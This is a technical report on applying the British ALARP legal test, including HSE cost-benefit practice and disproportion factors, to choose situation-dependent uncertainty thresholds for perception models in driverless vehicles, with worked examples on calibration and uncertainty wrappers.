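# Using the ALARP principle to set situation-dependent uncertainty thresholds for machine perception

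## What is the problem, and why bring in ALARP?

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into statements about the world. In a driverless vehicle, a learned model (one that engineers train on example data instead of programming rule by rule) turns camera images into reports such as "path clear". Some of these models attach an uncertainty to each output, which is an upper bound, held at a stated confidence, on the probability that the output is wrong in a dangerous way. Suppose the report is "path clear" and the bound is 1 in 50,000. The vehicle can act on the report and drive on, or it can slow down as though someone might be standing there. The choice depends on the acceptable uncertainty threshold, a number that somebody chose beforehand. The vehicle drives on if the threshold is 1 in 10,000, but slows down if it is 1 in 100,000.

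ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British test of whether a risk has been reduced far enough. The duty holder, the person or company legally responsible for the risk, must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test was developed around factories, process plants and railways, without camera models in mind. But it is a developed practice for deciding how much risk reduction is enough, and engineers who need an uncertainty threshold mostly lack such a practice.

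### From sensor to harm

A hazard is a situation or behaviour that can lead to harm. Its risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Failing to brake for a person is much the same hazard at 50 km/h as at walking pace, but the risk is very different. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the operation of an autonomous system into four steps, which are sense, understand, decide and act. In the vehicle, the camera records light, the learned model turns the pixels into something like "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, standing still", a planner picks a manoeuvre, and the brakes and steering carry it out. Sensing and understanding produce the system's world model, the information that the later steps rely on. The paper analyses errors in the world model separately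 from decisions that would be bad even if the world model were perfect. An uncertainty threshold helps only with errors in the world model, and not, for example, with a planner that drives too fast past a correctly detected child.

Most perception errors cause no harm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) contrasts missing a pedestrian with labelling a tree as a street lamp, which might not change the vehicle's behaviour. Even a serious error causes harm only in combination with other events. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on arguing the safety of perception components, gives the example of a vehicle waiting to turn left across traffic. If the vehicle misperceives several camera frames in a row, it may start the turn when an oncoming car is too close, and the two collide if that car cannot stop.

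So the overall error rate matters less than the rate of the dangerous kind of error. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one vehicle follows another closely and a model estimates the road friction available to the leader. If the estimate is too low, the follower's controller underestimates how hard the leader can brake and leaves too small a gap. An estimate that is too high makes the gap longer than necessary, which wastes road space but injures no one. The relevant uncertainty, u, is therefore only the uncertainty about whether the estimate is too low.

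Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, write the risk of using a model as an expected impact. For a finite list of situations s and outputs o, it comes to

R = Σ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here Pr(s) is how often the situation occurs, Pr(o | s) is how often the model gives output o in that situation, and I(s, o) is the impact that follows. The impact comes from decisions based on the output. Di Francesco and colleagues point out that a thoroughly unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development costs if nobody uses its outputs.

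The formula also shows how u differs from the model's miss rate, which is easy to confuse with it. If a model misses 1 pedestrian in 100 (an invented figure), then on a road where someone stands in the path in 1 frame out of 10,000, its "path clear" reports are wrong about once in a million. Outside a school, where someone is in the path in 1 frame out of 100, they are wrong about once in 10,000, so u is a hundred times higher even though the miss rate is the same.

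### Why some error always remains

With ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do and then check that it does. The first step is hard for machine perception. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes "pedestrian" as a concept that emerges from pixel values and exists on a different level from them. No one can list the pixel patterns that make a pedestrian, so developers specify the concept by example, with the images they collect and label.

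People can also disagree about what counts as a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, but people could still disagree about whether that includes someone pushing a bicycle or a child with one foot on a scooter. Such disagreement is one of seven sources of uncertainty the paper lists. The others are gaps in the situations that the training and test data cover, scenes in which important details are hidden, the limits of the sensors, labelling mistakes, doubt about what the model has learned, and differences between the training data and real roads.

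Testing does not close the gap either. A test set is a sample, and nobody knows exactly how often each kind of situation turns up in service, so a failure rate measured in testing only approximates the rate on the road. Road conditions also change after testing. Even under ideal conditions, a developer needs about 300,000 independent test cases without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100,000. No finite number of cases can show that the rate is zero. Ferreira and colleagues put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, at close to 91% in 2024. That figure gives a sense of how far models are from zero error, but it is not an estimate of u, because most confusions between ImageNet's categories would be harmless on a road.

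ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when something in the environment exposes a limitation of the design, even though every component works as built. For example, an overturned truck might expose such a limitation in a perception system whose training images showed only upright trucks.

Older driverless systems largely avoided the problem by controlling the environment. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains. Vehicles on public roads don't have these protections.

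If some error will always remain, safety cannot mean the absence of error. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* counts a learned system as acceptably safe when its failure rate is small enough to meet the acceptance criteria. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reports that aviation defines safety as the state in which risk is acceptable. Neither definition gives a number for what is acceptable, and the aviation paper adds that the field has no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components.

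### Acting on a wrong output, rejecting a right one

An uncertainty threshold determines which perception outputs the system uses to make decisions. If an output's uncertainty u is at or below the threshold, the system acts on it. If u is above the threshold, the system rejects the output and instead assumes the worst case, slows down, stops or calls a human.

The gate can let a wrong output through, so that the vehicle drives at a pedestrian the model missed. It can also reject a correct output, so that the vehicle brakes on an empty road. Lowering the uncertainty threshold stops more wrong outputs but also rejects more correct ones. At a threshold of zero, the gate rejects every output and the vehicle never drives.

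Lowering the uncertainty threshold may not make a system safer, because it rejects more correct outputs and the fallbacks this triggers carry their own dangers. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway, and that handing control to a human can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) reports that estimated uncertainty is in many cases so high that remedial action would be taken too often. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that safety manoeuvres against improbable failures can harm the vehicle's performance. Any calculation of the threshold therefore has to include both the time lost to rejections and the new risk they create.

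Di Francesco and colleagues priced both kinds of error in a quieter setting, the inspection of welds. They trained a model to find defects in radiographs and compared it with a human inspector whom they assumed, generously, to be perfect:

| True state of the weld | Human inspects all | Model alone | Human checks the model's most serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |

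The figures are expected costs per radiograph, including repairs and failures. The model is far cheaper on sound welds, where its £93 comes from needless repairs. It is far more expensive on cracked welds, even though it passed only 2 of the 64 in the test set as sound, because a crack that nobody repairs can lead to a failure costing tens of thousands of pounds. Adding a human check on the most serious findings reduces the needless repairs but not the missed cracks, since the human never sees those welds. This mixed arrangement is still the cheapest overall if more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound, assuming the three defect types are equally common. The better policy therefore depends on how often the danger is present and what a miss costs, both of which change from one street to the next for a driverless vehicle.

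### A threshold without a source

Groß and colleagues observe that most research is about how to estimate uncertainty during operation, and much less is about what to do with the estimate. In their own simulation, they assumed a threshold of 10⁻⁵ when a human driver supervises the vehicle and 10⁻⁶ when nobody does, but their paper does not derive these values. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* leaves its risk threshold as a free parameter between 0 and 1.

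Researchers who study how to detect bad outputs often set the threshold by convention so that 95% of valid inputs pass, then count how many invalid inputs the detector catches. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it would be backwards as a rule for driving, because it fixes the rate of needless rejections and leaves the rate of missed pedestrians uncontrolled.

The units are also a problem. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open issue how the probabilities of machine learning relate to those of safety engineering. In aviation, failure-rate requirements apply per hour of operation, as Fenn and colleagues explain, whereas u applies to a single output. A camera model with ten outputs a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every output were exactly at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the bound would allow an average of 0.36 dangerous errors an hour. How serious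 that is depends on whether the errors are consecutive. One bad frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, but a long enough run of them starts the bad left turn.

ALARP addresses this problem in terms of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies ideas from safety engineering to advanced AI, describes ALARP as underpinning safety assurance regulation in the UK. The principle already extends to autonomous systems, at least on paper. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) notes that a safety case typically has to show that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

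The test could plausibly supply the missing threshold for two reasons. It does not demand zero risk, which no learned model could deliver, and it compares the burden of each further measure with the risk that measure removes. Lowering the uncertainty threshold slightly is one such measure, because the system then lets fewer wrong outputs through but rejects more correct ones. A duty holder could keep lowering the threshold until the burden of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and use the threshold reached at that point.

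Di Francesco and colleagues address part of this problem by using ALARP to choose between inspection methods and to decide how much testing is worth paying for (they calculate up to £5,107 for a project with 100 radiographs of one defect type). But they stop when the cost of further verification exceeds its benefit, while the British test requires a duty holder to continue until the cost grossly exceeds the benefit. They also make these decisions before the model goes into use, whereas a threshold applies to every output while the system runs.

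We also lack a way to convert ALARP's limit on risk into a threshold on uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay call reducing uncertainty to an acceptable level "different, but complementary" to reducing risk to an acceptable level. Converting one to the other requires specifying how much harm a wrong output would do.

Two questions remain. The first is what threshold an ALARP test would give once someone has put figures on the harm of acting on a wrong output and the loss from rejecting a correct one. The second is whether the threshold may change with the situation, since hitting a missed obstacle dents a bumper at walking pace but can kill at 80 km/h. Groß and colleagues think it may, and that systems will perform better if they accept more uncertainty in less dangerous situations. Fenn and colleagues object that, at least in aviation, this would reduce margins that exist for unforeseen conditions.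 Better figures for harm and loss would sharpen the first answer but would not settle the second question, because the two groups disagree about what a safety margin is for.

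## How does ALARP decide when risk has been reduced enough?

The ALARP test came from a death in a British coal mine. Part of an underground roadway fell on a timberman named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless the owner could prove this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a presentation on safety case law.

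In the 1949 Court of Appeal case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" requires a computation. The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The National Coal Board lost because nobody had weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the judgment, records that the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports. An engineer who copied an uncertainty threshold of 10⁻⁵ from a research paper, without asking what a lower one would cost, would be in a similar position.

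The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put the same phrase into every employer's general duties. Section 2 covers risks to employees, and section 3 covers risks to everyone else the work affects. The statute uses "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers mostly say ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

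The duty holder bears the burden of proof. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, presumes that the duty holder will adopt the measure. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously not be. The difficult cases fall between these examples. Regulators do not consider whether a particular duty holder can afford the measure.

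### Three regions of risk

The comparison in the coal mine case sets no ceiling on risk. If every further measure were ruinously expensive, an extremely dangerous activity could pass. HSE therefore places the test inside a wider framework. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions, with these guideline boundaries for the risk of death:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | Consequence |
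|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE rules the activity out unless the duty holder can lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | People accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

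HSE also proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The upper limits rarely decide a case. Even in construction, the annual risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Road accidents killed about 1 person in 16,800 a year in the late 1990s, averaged over the whole population. That road risk is well inside the tolerable region, so the question is whether someone could reasonably do more to reduce it.

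The boundaries in the table apply to one person's risk over a year, so they can't be used directly as uncertainty thresholds. An operator would first have to know how many perception outputs affect the same person's safety in a year, and how often a wrong output leads to a death.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), written for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats the legal duty as separate from the three regions in the table. If every remaining measure would cost far too much, a risk can be ALARP and still be unacceptable. A broadly acceptable risk is not ALARP if the duty holder has failed to make a cheap improvement.

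HSE has sometimes been more relaxed about the lowest region. Its now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, assumed that measures beyond good practice were not reasonably practicable there, though operators should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. ONR's position is the safer guide for an adaptive threshold. The operator still has the duty on a low-risk street, although the lower risk may affect how much the operator has to do.

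### Good practice first, then two questions

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. The duty holder compares its controls with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that the regulator accepts as normally sufficient for that kind of risk. Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' guidance, then other written sources such as national and industry standards, and finally an industry's well-established but unwritten practices. HSE's working assumption is that whoever established the practice already balanced cost and risk correctly.

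Good practice can fall short of the best practice in use. A few companies may exceed the usual standard for reasons of their own, and HSE tells its staff not to enforce that higher standard on everyone else until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. ONR describes good practice as a concept of regulatory policy. It isn't law, so a duty holder may satisfy the legal duty in another way, but in practice the regulators expect the alternative to protect people at least as well.

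Good practice also applies when the danger is brief. If it calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, HSE expects the guard even when someone uses the machine for only a short time (ONR has separate rules for a "time at risk", a limited period in which risk is higher than normal). This makes it harder to justify relaxing a safeguard from one moment to the next.

There may be no relevant good practice for a new technology. HSE then expects the duty holder to use existing practice where it applies and to work out the rest from first principles. For a driverless vehicle, existing practice covers the brakes but not the uncertainty threshold.

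ONR reduces first-principles reasoning to two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that? Answering the first question takes engineering knowledge. ONR wants duty holders to start from the safest option and to include partial measures and combinations of measures. For a perception system, the options might include a lower uncertainty threshold, a second type of sensor, a lower speed limit and more training data from night driving.

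The second question is about gross disproportion, and it can often be answered without numbers. An experienced inspector can recognise a measure that costs a great deal and barely changes the risk. If a measure is cheap and removes a serious risk, the duty holder has to adopt it.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of major hazard sites, requires duty holders to implement every option or combination of options that is reasonably practicable. It also rules out accepting a less protective option merely because it is significantly cheaper. So if a second sensor would reduce uncertainty at reasonable cost, an operator could not justify a high uncertainty threshold by showing that a lower one would cause too much braking. The design as a whole, including the threshold, would have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

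Where a decision is not clear-cut, the duty holder can use cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both sides of the comparison in money. HSE does not allow this analysis to be the sole argument for an ALARP decision, to undermine existing standards and good practice, or to justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. A formula for the uncertainty threshold could therefore support an ALARP case, but the case would have to rest mainly on the engineering argument.

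### What counts as cost and benefit

The money value of safety benefits is based on the value of preventing a fatality, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. HSE explains that a value of £1m means an average person would pay about £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It does not mean that any particular person's life is worth £1m, and it has nothing to do with compensation.

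In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1m, a figure taken from the government's appraisal of road schemes, and doubled it for deaths from cancer. By 2008 the figure for major hazard sites was about £1.65m. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, raises the 2001 figure in line with retail prices to about £2.5m for 2025, which the association calls a minimum.

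The duty holder may count the costs of installation, training, operation and maintenance. It may also count continuing losses if the measure slows production, which is the industrial counterpart of a vehicle braking more often. It must subtract any savings, such as avoided damage to the plant. If it fits a deluxe version where a standard one would do, it cannot count the extra cost.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views in the association's files, excludes costs that fall on anyone other than the company responsible for the risk. If a driverless taxi wrongly detects a pedestrian and stops, the company could count the fares it loses, but apparently not the time lost by drivers stuck behind the taxi.

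When a safety measure creates new risks, HSE deducts them from its benefit. For example, if a chemical site stores a hazardous liquid in drums instead of a bulk tank, the neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums run more risk. ONR warns that a safety system can also create risk by activating when nothing is wrong, which is a closer parallel to rejecting a perception output. The dangers of needless braking would likewise reduce the benefit of a lower threshold.

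HSE limits which effects of a safety measure an employer must consider. Railway operators, for example, owe the same duty as other employers. A safety measure that raises fares might lead some passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous than travelling by train, but HSE holds that the operator need not consider this. The operator controls its fares but not the many other things that determine how people travel, so it cannot work out the effect on overall risk. HSE leaves such questions to the government.

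If HSE's reasoning about railways also applies to roads, developers of driverless vehicles could not justify a high uncertainty threshold by arguing that overcautious vehicles lead to more deaths because frustrated customers go back to driving themselves. Their argument may be correct, and a minister could take it into account when writing the rules.

### A chemical plant in numbers

The 2004 checklist includes a worked example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run. The draft valued a death at £1.25m. The table below uses £2.5m and assumes that the draft's values for injuries should also be doubled.

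| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £2,500,000 | £500 |
| Serious injury | 40 | £280,000 | £112 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £22,000 | £44 |
| Total | | | £656 |

Each figure in the last column is the number of people times the value per person times 1 in 100,000. Over 25 years the total is £16,400, twice the £8,200 in the draft. The total is small because the explosion, though it would be catastrophic, is so unlikely.

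The duty holder then applies a disproportion factor, D, which is the multiple of the safety benefit that a measure may cost before the duty holder can refuse it. In symbols, the duty holder must adopt a measure unless

C > D × B

where C is the net cost of the measure and B is the money value of the harm it prevents. The checklist regards a factor above 10 as unlikely for this plant. With D = 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to £164,000 to eliminate the explosion risk.

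An automatic shutdown system might cost £50,000 to install and £4,000 a year to maintain, and prevent nine explosions out of ten (these figures are invented). On average, it would avert 0.0045 deaths and some injuries over the life of the plant. Simple addition gives a cost of £150,000 and a benefit of £14,760. The cost is 10.2 times the benefit, so at D = 10 the company could apparently refuse to install it.

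Analysts discount future sums, giving them less weight, because people prefer to pay later rather than sooner. HSE recommends discounting costs at 3.5% a year. It uses an effective rate of 1.5% for safety benefits because it assumes that people value safety more as they become richer, and that this offsets about 2 percentage points of the discount.

At those rates, 25 years of maintenance costs about £65,900 in today's money, which brings the total cost to £115,900. The benefit falls much less, to about £12,200. The cost is now 9.5 times the benefit, so the company has to install the system. For cases like this, HSE requires a duty holder who rejects a measure on undiscounted figures to show that discounting would not change the decision.

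In any case, neither ratio is precise enough to support a refusal. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance of an explosion were 3 in 100,000 a year, the discounted ratio would be about 3.2. The checklist calls for cautious inputs or a test of how the result changes when the inputs do. Under the checklist, a ratio of 10.2 would not be a compelling reason to refuse when an input could be wrong by a factor of three.

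### The last step can be the worst value

The pipeline operators' guide compares several measures on the same pipe. For each measure, it divides the yearly cost by the casualties averted per year, divides the result by £2.5m, and checks the final ratio against a limit of 10. The figures are fictional, and the guide spreads capital costs evenly over 40 years without discounting.

| Measure | Cost per year | Casualties averted per year | Ratio |
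|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban pipe: more patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | 4.1 |
| Suburban pipe: protective slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | 3.4 |
| Rural pipe: protective slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | 10.1 |
| Rural pipe: new thick-walled pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | 24.9 |

UKOPA concludes that the suburban risk is not yet ALARP, because neither measure there has a grossly disproportionate cost. It rejects the thick-walled pipe. The rural slabs are borderline, and UKOPA tells the operator to check that its assumptions err on the side of safety before rejecting the slabs.

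The ratio of 24.9 for the thick-walled pipe is an average over its whole risk reduction, most of which the slabs would achieve for less money. Going from slabs to the new pipe costs another £15,625 a year and averts only about 0.00003 more casualties. That is nearly £500m per casualty averted, about 200 times the value of preventing a fatality.

HSE tells inspectors to compare all options with the same baseline, which works for a short list of separate measures. But an uncertainty threshold can change by any amount, so comparing it only with the starting point could hide a last step that isn't worthwhile. If lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ removed nearly all of the risk, a further cut to 10⁻⁶ might still look good when averaged with the first, even if it caused more braking and removed almost no risk. A calculation for thresholds has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each further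 reduction separately.

### How gross is gross?

Neither Parliament nor the courts have said how large the disproportion factor should be. The most familiar numbers come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high.

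HSE's inspectors of major hazards use a similar range. They expect a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. In between, they rely on professional judgement. HSE's general rule is that the factor rises with the risk, but it has no algorithm for calculating the factor. The pipeline operators recommend 10 unless a company has established its own value, and Ireland's energy regulator wants a robust justification for anything below 10.

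If preventing a fatality is valued at £2.5m, a factor of 2 means spending up to £5m for each death averted, and a factor of 10 means spending up to £25m. The shutdown system at the chemical plant would be compulsory at a factor of 10 but optional at a factor of 2.

The rule that the factor rises with the risk could also make an adaptive threshold more sensitive to danger. Lowering the threshold already brings a larger benefit on a fast road with many pedestrians. If the factor rose there too, the operator would have to give up more for each unit of that benefit. But HSE ties the factor to the overall level of individual and societal risk, and it measures individual risk over a year. It does not say in its guidance that the factor should change as a vehicle turns from one street into another.

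### Is gross disproportion a mistake?

In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve an apparent conflict between the ALARP test and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The ordinary rule is to adopt a safety improvement only if its cost does not exceed its benefit. Some regulators read ALARP as requiring improvements even when their costs substantially, but not grossly, exceed their benefits.

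A high factor can lead to more deaths overall if it diverts money from better uses, even though it looks cautious to the regulator of one industry. At a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £25m to avert one death. If other measures were available at £2.5m per death averted, the same money could avert ten.

HSE does not accept this argument for railways. When it considers whether an operator should invest in safety, it leaves to the government the question of whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service. This division of responsibilities is reasonable, and money that a railway saves on signalling would not automatically go to hospitals. Neither point shows that the extra spending on signalling is worthwhile.

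HSE defends the factor by arguing that there should be a "transparent bias on the side of health and safety", and that a duty holder needs to err on the side of safety when it computes costs and benefits. One way to understand the factor is as a margin for error, because accident frequencies are often guesses and the company that makes the guesses also pays for the measure. A factor of 10 gives some protection if the company guesses too low.

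If the factor is only a margin for error, it should shrink as the estimates improve. It could also count the same caution twice, because HSE already asks for cautious estimates before anyone applies the factor, and the uncertainty u of a perception output is itself an upper bound. An operator that combined a very conservative u with a factor of 10 might set a far lower threshold than intended.

But fairness better explains why the factor should rise with the level of risk than a margin for error does. A pedestrian gains little from a taxi company's savings and has not agreed to bear the risk, and the case for protecting them grows stronger as the risk grows. If fairness is the reason for the factor, better data would not reduce it. HSE's guidance contains elements of both justifications, and someone who sets a threshold would have to decide how much weight to give each.

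Lawyers have also criticised the gross disproportion test. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. On that view, an employer only has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for a change in the test. Both regulators still rely on the 1949 judgment in their guidance, and ONR restated the test in October 2025.

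A month later the UK government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended replacing the test with one of what is "proportionate", taking several aspects of the level of risk into account. Its interim report had already blamed a culture of risk aversion on how duty holders and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". The government's reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), gives the example of regulatory guidance that set a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the yearly radiation dose that nuclear sites give the public. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government considers the target too conservative and says it leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

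In its March 2026 reply, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry after a consultation, but it did not adopt the Taskforce's wording outright. It also promised to maintain the level of protection for workers and the public, and said it intended to finalise any changes before the end of the year. A definition for nuclear sites would not by itself change the duty on operators of chemical plants, railways or driverless vehicles, but it could give them a new argument for a lower factor.

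## How does a running system estimate the uncertainty of a perception output?

The uncertainty u has to be an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous error. Most object detectors draw a box around each object they find and attach a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 0.98". Subtracting this raw score from 1 gives 0.02, but the result usually isn't such a bound, so it can't simply be used as u.

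*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains that the scores many models provide are mostly not real probabilities, and that they tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data. A detector also scores only the objects it finds, so its scores don't cover the dangerous error, which is missing a pedestrian. The detector outputs no box for a missed pedestrian, and the rest of the vehicle receives "path clear".

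### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. A prediction with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time, as the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) puts it. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Reports | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 10 points |
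| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0 points |

The detector is overconfident by 10 percentage points when its score is 0.9 and calibrated when its score is 0.6. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighting each by its share of the reports. Here 60% of the reports have a score of 0.9 and 40% have a score of 0.6, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

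Engineers can correct the confidence scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal score by a constant chosen so that the confidence scores fit a set of held-out examples as well as possible. In a model with two possible answers, an internal score of 4 corresponds to 98% confidence. Dividing it by 2 lowers the confidence to 88%.

But a calibrated score can still be badly wrong in a particular situation. A model that reports "path clear" 10,000 times, each time with 99% confidence, and is wrong 100 times is perfectly calibrated. If 8,000 of those reports came by day, with 20 errors, and 2,000 at night, with 80 errors, then the error rate at night is 4%, four times what the score implies.

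A calibrated score is also only a best estimate. If a model makes no errors in 100 tests, the best estimate of its error rate is zero. But a model with a true error rate of 3% would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20, so a safety decision needs to be based on the upper end of the range of plausible error rates.

### The uncertainty wrapper

In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed a way to get such an upper bound. An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds an existing model and estimates its uncertainty while treating it as a black box. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, the German software engineering institute where the idea originated, have since tried it on traffic signs, pedestrians and blood cells.

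Engineers start by naming the dangerous failure mode, such as a report of "path clear" when someone is in the path.

Next, they choose quality factors, which are conditions that affect how hard an input is to interpret. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used nine for traffic signs, including rain, darkness, haze, a dirty lens and motion blur. The system has to measure these factors while it runs, for example with a rain sensor or a second model that recognises rain. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) points out that realistic uncertainty estimates and accurate outputs do not necessarily require the same inputs. For example, a rain sensor can help to predict when a camera model will miss a pedestrian, even though the sensor can't detect pedestrians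 itself.

A decision tree, which is a series of questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is it dark?", then sorts situations into groups. An algorithm chooses the questions that best separate situations where the model tends to be right from those where it tends to be wrong.

The engineers now run the model on fresh labelled examples. These must be representative of the intended use, and they must not have helped to build the tree. In each group, the engineers count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the highest rate at which so few failures would still occur 5% of the time, if the engineers want 95% confidence. Some invented results show how it behaves:

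| Group | Test outputs | Dangerous errors | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 60,000 | 3 | 0.005% | 0.013% |
| Rain at night | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.97% |
| Fog | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |

While the vehicle drives, the wrapper measures the conditions, finds the matching group and attaches that group's bound to the output. The model made no errors in fog, but the bound for fog is about 46 times the bound for dry daylight because there were so few tests in fog.

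Finally, the wrapper checks whether the system is inside its intended scope. If engineers built a traffic-sign model for Germany, the vehicle's GPS position shows whether it is still there. No one can collect representative examples of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach make the worst-case assumption that outputs there are never correct. If u_q is the bound for the group and u_s is the probability of being out of scope, then

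u = 1 − (1 − u_q)(1 − u_s)

In dry daylight, u_q is 0.013%. If the chance that the vehicle is out of scope, u_s, is 0.1%, then u rises to about 0.11%, nearly nine times u_q. More testing inside the scope cannot bring u below u_s.

A GPS position is easy to check, but an unfamiliar scene is much harder to recognise. Czarnecki and Salay describe one method, in which a second network learns to reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image poorly, the image is probably unlike anything in the training set. Converting the reconstruction error into a trustworthy probability of one in 100,000 is harder. The traffic-sign and blood-cell studies both left out the scope model and assumed that every input was in scope, so their results don't test this part of the wrapper.

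### What the wrapper's bound covers

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested wrappers on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. The detector was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which made it far from fit for the road, but the study was evaluating the uncertainty estimates. The plain decision tree's estimates of uncertainty were almost never too low.

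A drawback of the tree is that u jumps at the boundaries between groups. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall in one group and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres in another with a very different bound. If the acceptable uncertainty threshold lies between the two bounds, the vehicle will accept one output and reject the other even though the situations are nearly identical.

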